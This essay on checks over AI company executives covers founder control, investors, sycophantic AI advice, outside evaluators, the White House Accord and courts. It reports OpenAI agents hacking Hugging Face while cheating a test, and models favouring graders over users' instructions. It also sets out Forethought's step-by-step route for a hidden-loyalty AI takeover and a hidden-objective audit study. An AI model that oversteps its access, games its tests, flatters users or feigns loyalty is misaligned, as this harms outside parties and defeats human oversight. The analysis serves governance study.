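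At Alphabet, Page and Brin have just over half of the votes, but neither is an executive. They hired Sundar Pichai as chief executive and could have the board remove him, so he answers to two people who know the business well. Thousands of other shareholders have almost no say. The company has also turned down an outside check on its AI work. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended years of talks about giving more legal independence to DeepMind, the laboratory it bought in 2014. DeepMind's managers had sought this, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI.

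Of the AI companies, Microsoft has the most conventional checks on its chief executive. Each share has one vote, no shareholder has anything near a majority, and a majority of directors can remove Satya Nadella, who is both chairman and chief executive. His predecessor, Steve Ballmer, announced his retirement in 2013 after directors had pressed him to change the company faster, although he described the decision as his own. Those directors wanted better results, and nothing suggests that Microsoft's directors would be equally firm about a profitable but dangerous AI model.

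In September 2026, Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct that requires its models never to resist correction or shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues approve of that rule but note that it doesn't settle who decides to shut a model down. In slides comparing the companies, Gadinis (2026) makes a similar point about legal structures, which assign authority over safety but don't direct how people use it. In 2023 Microsoft, which has the most ordinary structure of the six, did more than any other company to defeat OpenAI's unusual structure.

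### A stop from outside

The United States government has shown it can take a leading model off the market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline, Fortune (2026) reported. This meets the last requirement in *Who Can Say No?* better than anything inside the companies, because the government used its power and Anthropic obeyed.

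However, the order was not a neutral safety decision. The government had already blacklisted Anthropic in March over national security, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated when the models went offline. An official who can stop a model to protect the public can also stop it to punish a company. Earlier that month, Dario Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block or reverse a release when independent testers found unacceptable risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). That power would be harder to abuse because it would depend on evidence that outsiders could examine, but it would also be slower to use.

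Toner told Axios that government tests before each release could easily become rushed, and that a company can misuse or leak a model it never releases. She would rather have outsiders assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every three months. The head of an AI company can use an unreleased model for his own projects, and a committee or official who can only halt releases would have no say over that.

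## Would more capable AI weaken the checks that remain?

An executive could also use an unreleased model to do work he now needs people for. Staff, investors, directors, auditors and judges restrain the head of a company partly because he depends on them and partly because they can find out what he is doing. More capable AI could make him less dependent on them, but it could also help them find out more. Researchers have measured how AI advice changes people's judgement and, to a small extent, how AI helps auditors. Claims about what happens when an executive replaces most of his staff with AI systems still rest on argument.

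### Staff

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and some of these people refuse orders or report them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from this point in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They think that if AI systems outperformed the best human experts at tasks such as planning, persuasion and weapons development, three developments would make it easier for one person or a small group to seize power, even in an established democracy.

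- Singular loyalty: an institution replaces its staff with AI systems that obey its head. Nobody has to plan anything sinister. Managers might train the systems to follow any legal instruction because stricter limits would slow the work down.
- Hidden loyalty: AI systems appear to serve a company or government but secretly serve one person.
- Exclusive access: a few people have far more capable systems than anyone else, because the company keeps its best models from the public and later from most of its own staff.

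Losing staff as a check would matter in ordinary companies, not only in coups, because employees expose some frauds. Suppose everyone who knows of a fraud has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 40 people know, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 87 per cent. If AI systems do most of the work and only four people know, the chance is 19 per cent. An executive who needs only four colleagues can also choose all four for their loyalty.

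The check may weaken suddenly rather than gradually, though. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of a company's work, but the company cannot finish its product without the engineers who do the rest. A walkout by those engineers would stop the company, and each would be harder to replace than before. Their leverage would last until AI could do the remaining tasks too, and might then disappear within months.

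Staff don't always restrain the person in charge. In 2023, OpenAI's staff helped reverse the board's dismissal of their chief executive, Sam Altman. With AI systems in those jobs, he would have been easier to dismiss if the systems followed the board's formal decisions, and almost impossible to dismiss if they followed his personal instructions.

AI systems might also refuse improper orders. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help anyone bypass a company's security. Unlike an employee, a system that refuses has no career to lose. But the person it refuses may be able to have it retrained, and it would not try to prevent that under a rule like Microsoft's draft requirement that models never resist correction.

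### From a company to a state

To turn control of a company into control of a country, a chief executive would need several things to go right. The table shows the main route that Forethought describes for the head of an AI company.

| Step | What has to be true | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over the company's research | They can do nearly all of it without human help | AI already speeds up this work, but that is not the same as replacing the people who direct it |
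| The head decides whom the systems obey | Directors, engineers and security staff cannot stop him | They can object while the company still needs them |
| Later systems inherit a hidden loyalty | Tests fail to find it | Methods of detection will improve too |
| Governments and armed forces rely on the systems | Rivalry or a crisis overcomes their caution | They can buy from several suppliers |
| The systems help him against the state | They obey illegal orders, and nobody left can resist | They may refuse, or do something he did not want |

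Small disagreements about how likely each step is lead to large disagreements about how likely the outcome is. If each of the five steps has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the previous one has, the whole sequence has a 33 per cent chance. If each has a 50 per cent chance, that falls to 3 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and the five steps are not the only route. For example, a company might gain such a lead in technology and industry that the state could no longer enforce decisions against it, even if the armed forces had never bought its systems. A head of state could also gain control of military AI through his official authority, without a company's help.

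Davidson and his co-authors accept that all this depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and that experts disagree about whether and when it will arrive. They add that planting a hidden loyalty in a major AI system in 2025 would have taken a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably have noticed.

A serious objection is that developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably loyal to anyone. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test of their hacking skills. Nobody had ordered the attack. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, a safety research group that had worked with OpenAI before, reports that as training continued, models could increasingly favour the preferences of whatever graded their answers over users' instructions or the stated wishes of OpenAI's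 leaders. An executive who relied on such systems would be taking a large risk. Davidson and his co-authors reply that he might not realise the risk. Systems that only pretended to be loyal could help him seize power and then take it from him.

Auditors may also be able to find a hidden loyalty. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested something similar by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but couldn't see its inner workings or training data, failed. A developer trying to defeat an audit would make the task harder, but the experiment suggests that auditors need much more than the ability to chat with a model.

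Competition would also help, since a rival with equally good systems could expose or resist an executive who tried to take control. Forethought expected rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers, and it regards a single dominant project as much more dangerous than several. In late 2026, several American companies were still competing at the frontier.

Of the three developments, singular loyalty seems the most likely to affect companies, because it requires no secrecy and saves money. An executive who automates jobs could end up with a staff that never objects, whether or not he wanted one.

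### Money

Investors can restrain a founder only while he needs their money. Davidson and his co-authors imagine a company that automates most kinds of work and attracts trillions of dollars in revenue and investment. It could eventually pay for its own plans and ignore anyone who objected.

AI companies in 2026 were still a long way from this. SpaceX and Anthropic listed that year, and OpenAI plans to follow. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what*, AI companies have been seeking valuations of a trillion dollars or more. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are different because their older businesses earn large profits, so new investors already have less influence over them.

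Higher revenue doesn't necessarily end a company's dependence on investors. Suppose a company earns $100 billion a year, spends $60 billion running its models, and wants to invest $150 billion in data centres. It needs $110 billion from outside. If its revenue and running costs both grow fivefold, it has $200 billion left over and can pay for the data centres itself. But its rivals would probably also be growing and planning bigger data centres, so it might need outside money again to keep up. A company is most likely to stop needing investors when its lead is so large that it no longer has to race, and that is also when a check on it would matter most.

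*What Do Firms Do with Cash Windfalls?* (1994), by Olivier Blanchard, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer, followed 11 companies that had won or settled large lawsuits, which brought in cash without improving their prospects. The managers tended to spend the money on keeping the company large and independent with themselves in charge, rather than returning it to shareholders. The sample is small, but the study isolates the effect of money better than most.

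Even so, investors have less influence than the amount of money companies need from them would imply. They can bargain before they buy, but those who bought shares in SpaceX and Anthropic accepted founder control. Investors also do not necessarily want more caution, since OpenAI's investors sided with Altman in 2023.

### Advice that agrees with you

AI could also affect an executive's judgement by changing whom he consults. José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead (*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, *Harvard Business Review*, 2025). Some then discussed their forecasts with peers, others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone could revise. Those who talked to peers became more cautious, while those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their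 forecasts turned out worse.

The experiment is limited because everyone forecast the same share, Nvidia. Their errors therefore tended to go in the same direction, and optimism would have looked like good judgement if the price had soared. Models have also changed since then. The peers' careers didn't depend on the executives they spoke to, whereas colleagues often flatter a powerful executive. He might therefore get worse advice from people inside his own company than the participants got from their peers.

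In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or harming others. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more.

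In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 participants. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people more extreme and more certain in their views, and more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence. They considered the agreeable chatbot unbiased and the one that disagreed with them biased. The flattered executives in Park and colleagues' survey made a similar mistake.

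These effects were measured in ordinary people over minutes or hours, and nobody has shown that an AI adviser makes a chief executive more overconfident over several years. Developers can also change how much a model flatters its users. OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had become too flattering. An executive could ask an AI system for the strongest case against his plan without anyone having to risk a career by making it, but he would have to want that answer and be willing to act on it.

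### What directors and auditors could see

Directors meet a few times a year and mostly see what managers give them. AI could let them check thousands of contracts, complaints or safety records without relying on the chief executive's summary. There is some evidence that earlier kinds of AI improved audits. *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?* (Anastassia Fedyk, James Hodson and colleagues, 2022) found that when large audit firms invested markedly more in AI, their clients became 5 per cent less likely to have to correct their accounts. The gain is modest, and other improvements at the firms that invested in AI may explain part of it.

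AI could also help shareholders choose better directors. In *Selecting Directors Using Machine Learning* (2021), Isil Erel, Léa Stern, Chenhao Tan and Michael Weisbach trained algorithms to predict how much support directors would later receive from shareholders. The directors whom the algorithms rated poorly did do worse. But a founder with most of the votes can ignore such a prediction, and may prefer a director who is rated poorly for being too obliging.

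The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows the current limits of AI as a tool for investigators. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as "significantly worse" than that of human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Without the agents, though, they could have read much less in that time.

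Better tools will help both executives and the people who oversee them, but not equally. An executive can use his company's strongest model, while its directors and regulators may have to use one the company chose to sell them. Directors and regulators also need access to records that the company controls.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Reuters reported in October that both companies then sought considerable control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

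The resulting agreements differ a good deal.

| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can, except customer data, privileged legal information and model architecture | Its findings without approval, after narrow redactions that it can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Its findings, if Anthropic approves |
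| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected models and training records, and staff whom OpenAI approves | Two reports, after redactions whose effect it can explain |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | Results on released models only |

The terms for the two Anthropic evaluators come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI also named METR and Goodfire, a firm that studies the inner workings of models, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers.

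OpenAI's arrangements for outside evaluators fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responds that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

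OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It said they had improperly shared information with outside collaborators, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He takes no position on whether that was fair, but thinks it may discourage others from talking to evaluators. The three researchers say OpenAI is retreating from Altman's pledge.

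Anthropic's agreement with METR is stronger, but six people cannot examine everything a large AI company does. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice. Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, also raised a question of independence. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two already had a joint business, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from its other work for Enron in 2000 than from the audit. American law has since restricted what else auditors may sell to the companies they audit, but no such law covers AI evaluators.

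No evaluator can stop a model under any of these agreements. Transluce comes closest, because it will send its full findings to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which can halt a release. The agreements are even weaker as checks on an executive. The company decides what evaluators see, so they are more likely to catch a model misbehaving than an executive misusing one. Mowshowitz notes that none of OpenAI's four assessments covers whether the company keeps its own safety commitments.

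### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft was not among the signatories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

- the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
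- an internal team checks that this monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too;
- an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord creates no legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding. It also does not set up a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year. They would also "aim to" have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

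The Accord covers more companies than the evaluator pledges do, but the board committee would be more independent of the founders at some companies than at others. At Meta and SpaceX, its members would owe their seats to the founder. At Anthropic, the trust picks most of the directors, so the committee would have more protection from the founders. Even a committee that is independent only on paper can receive an auditor's report and put awkward questions on the record, which is more than Hollinger's audit committee did.

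The government may later want more than voluntary promises. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, says a new federal Super Intelligence Force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October. The Accord says its measures might eventually become law. Voluntary promises can also acquire some legal force, because companies that repeat them to investors could face claims of misleading those investors if they break the promises.

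### Courts

Courts often rely on what colleagues and directors say under oath, as they did in the FTX and Tesla cases. If AI systems had done those people's jobs, there would have been fewer witnesses. The records might have been better, since AI systems can log every instruction they receive, but only if the company kept the logs and someone could obtain them. Delaware's 2025 amendments narrowed which company documents shareholders may demand to inspect.

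It is also unclear who would be responsible when an AI system effectively makes a bad decision. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that companies can already use AI widely even though the law does not clearly answer this question. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. If courts extended that protection to AI analysis, a founder could use his own AI systems to produce the report that protects his board from liability. If courts refused, directors would have a stronger reason to question the systems' output.

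Prosecutors can still compel a company to hand over evidence, which no evaluator or auditor under the Accord can do. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its systems, and that the company put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on these allegations. If the case proceeds, the state can demand internal records and question executives under oath, including about matters OpenAI has not opened to its evaluators.
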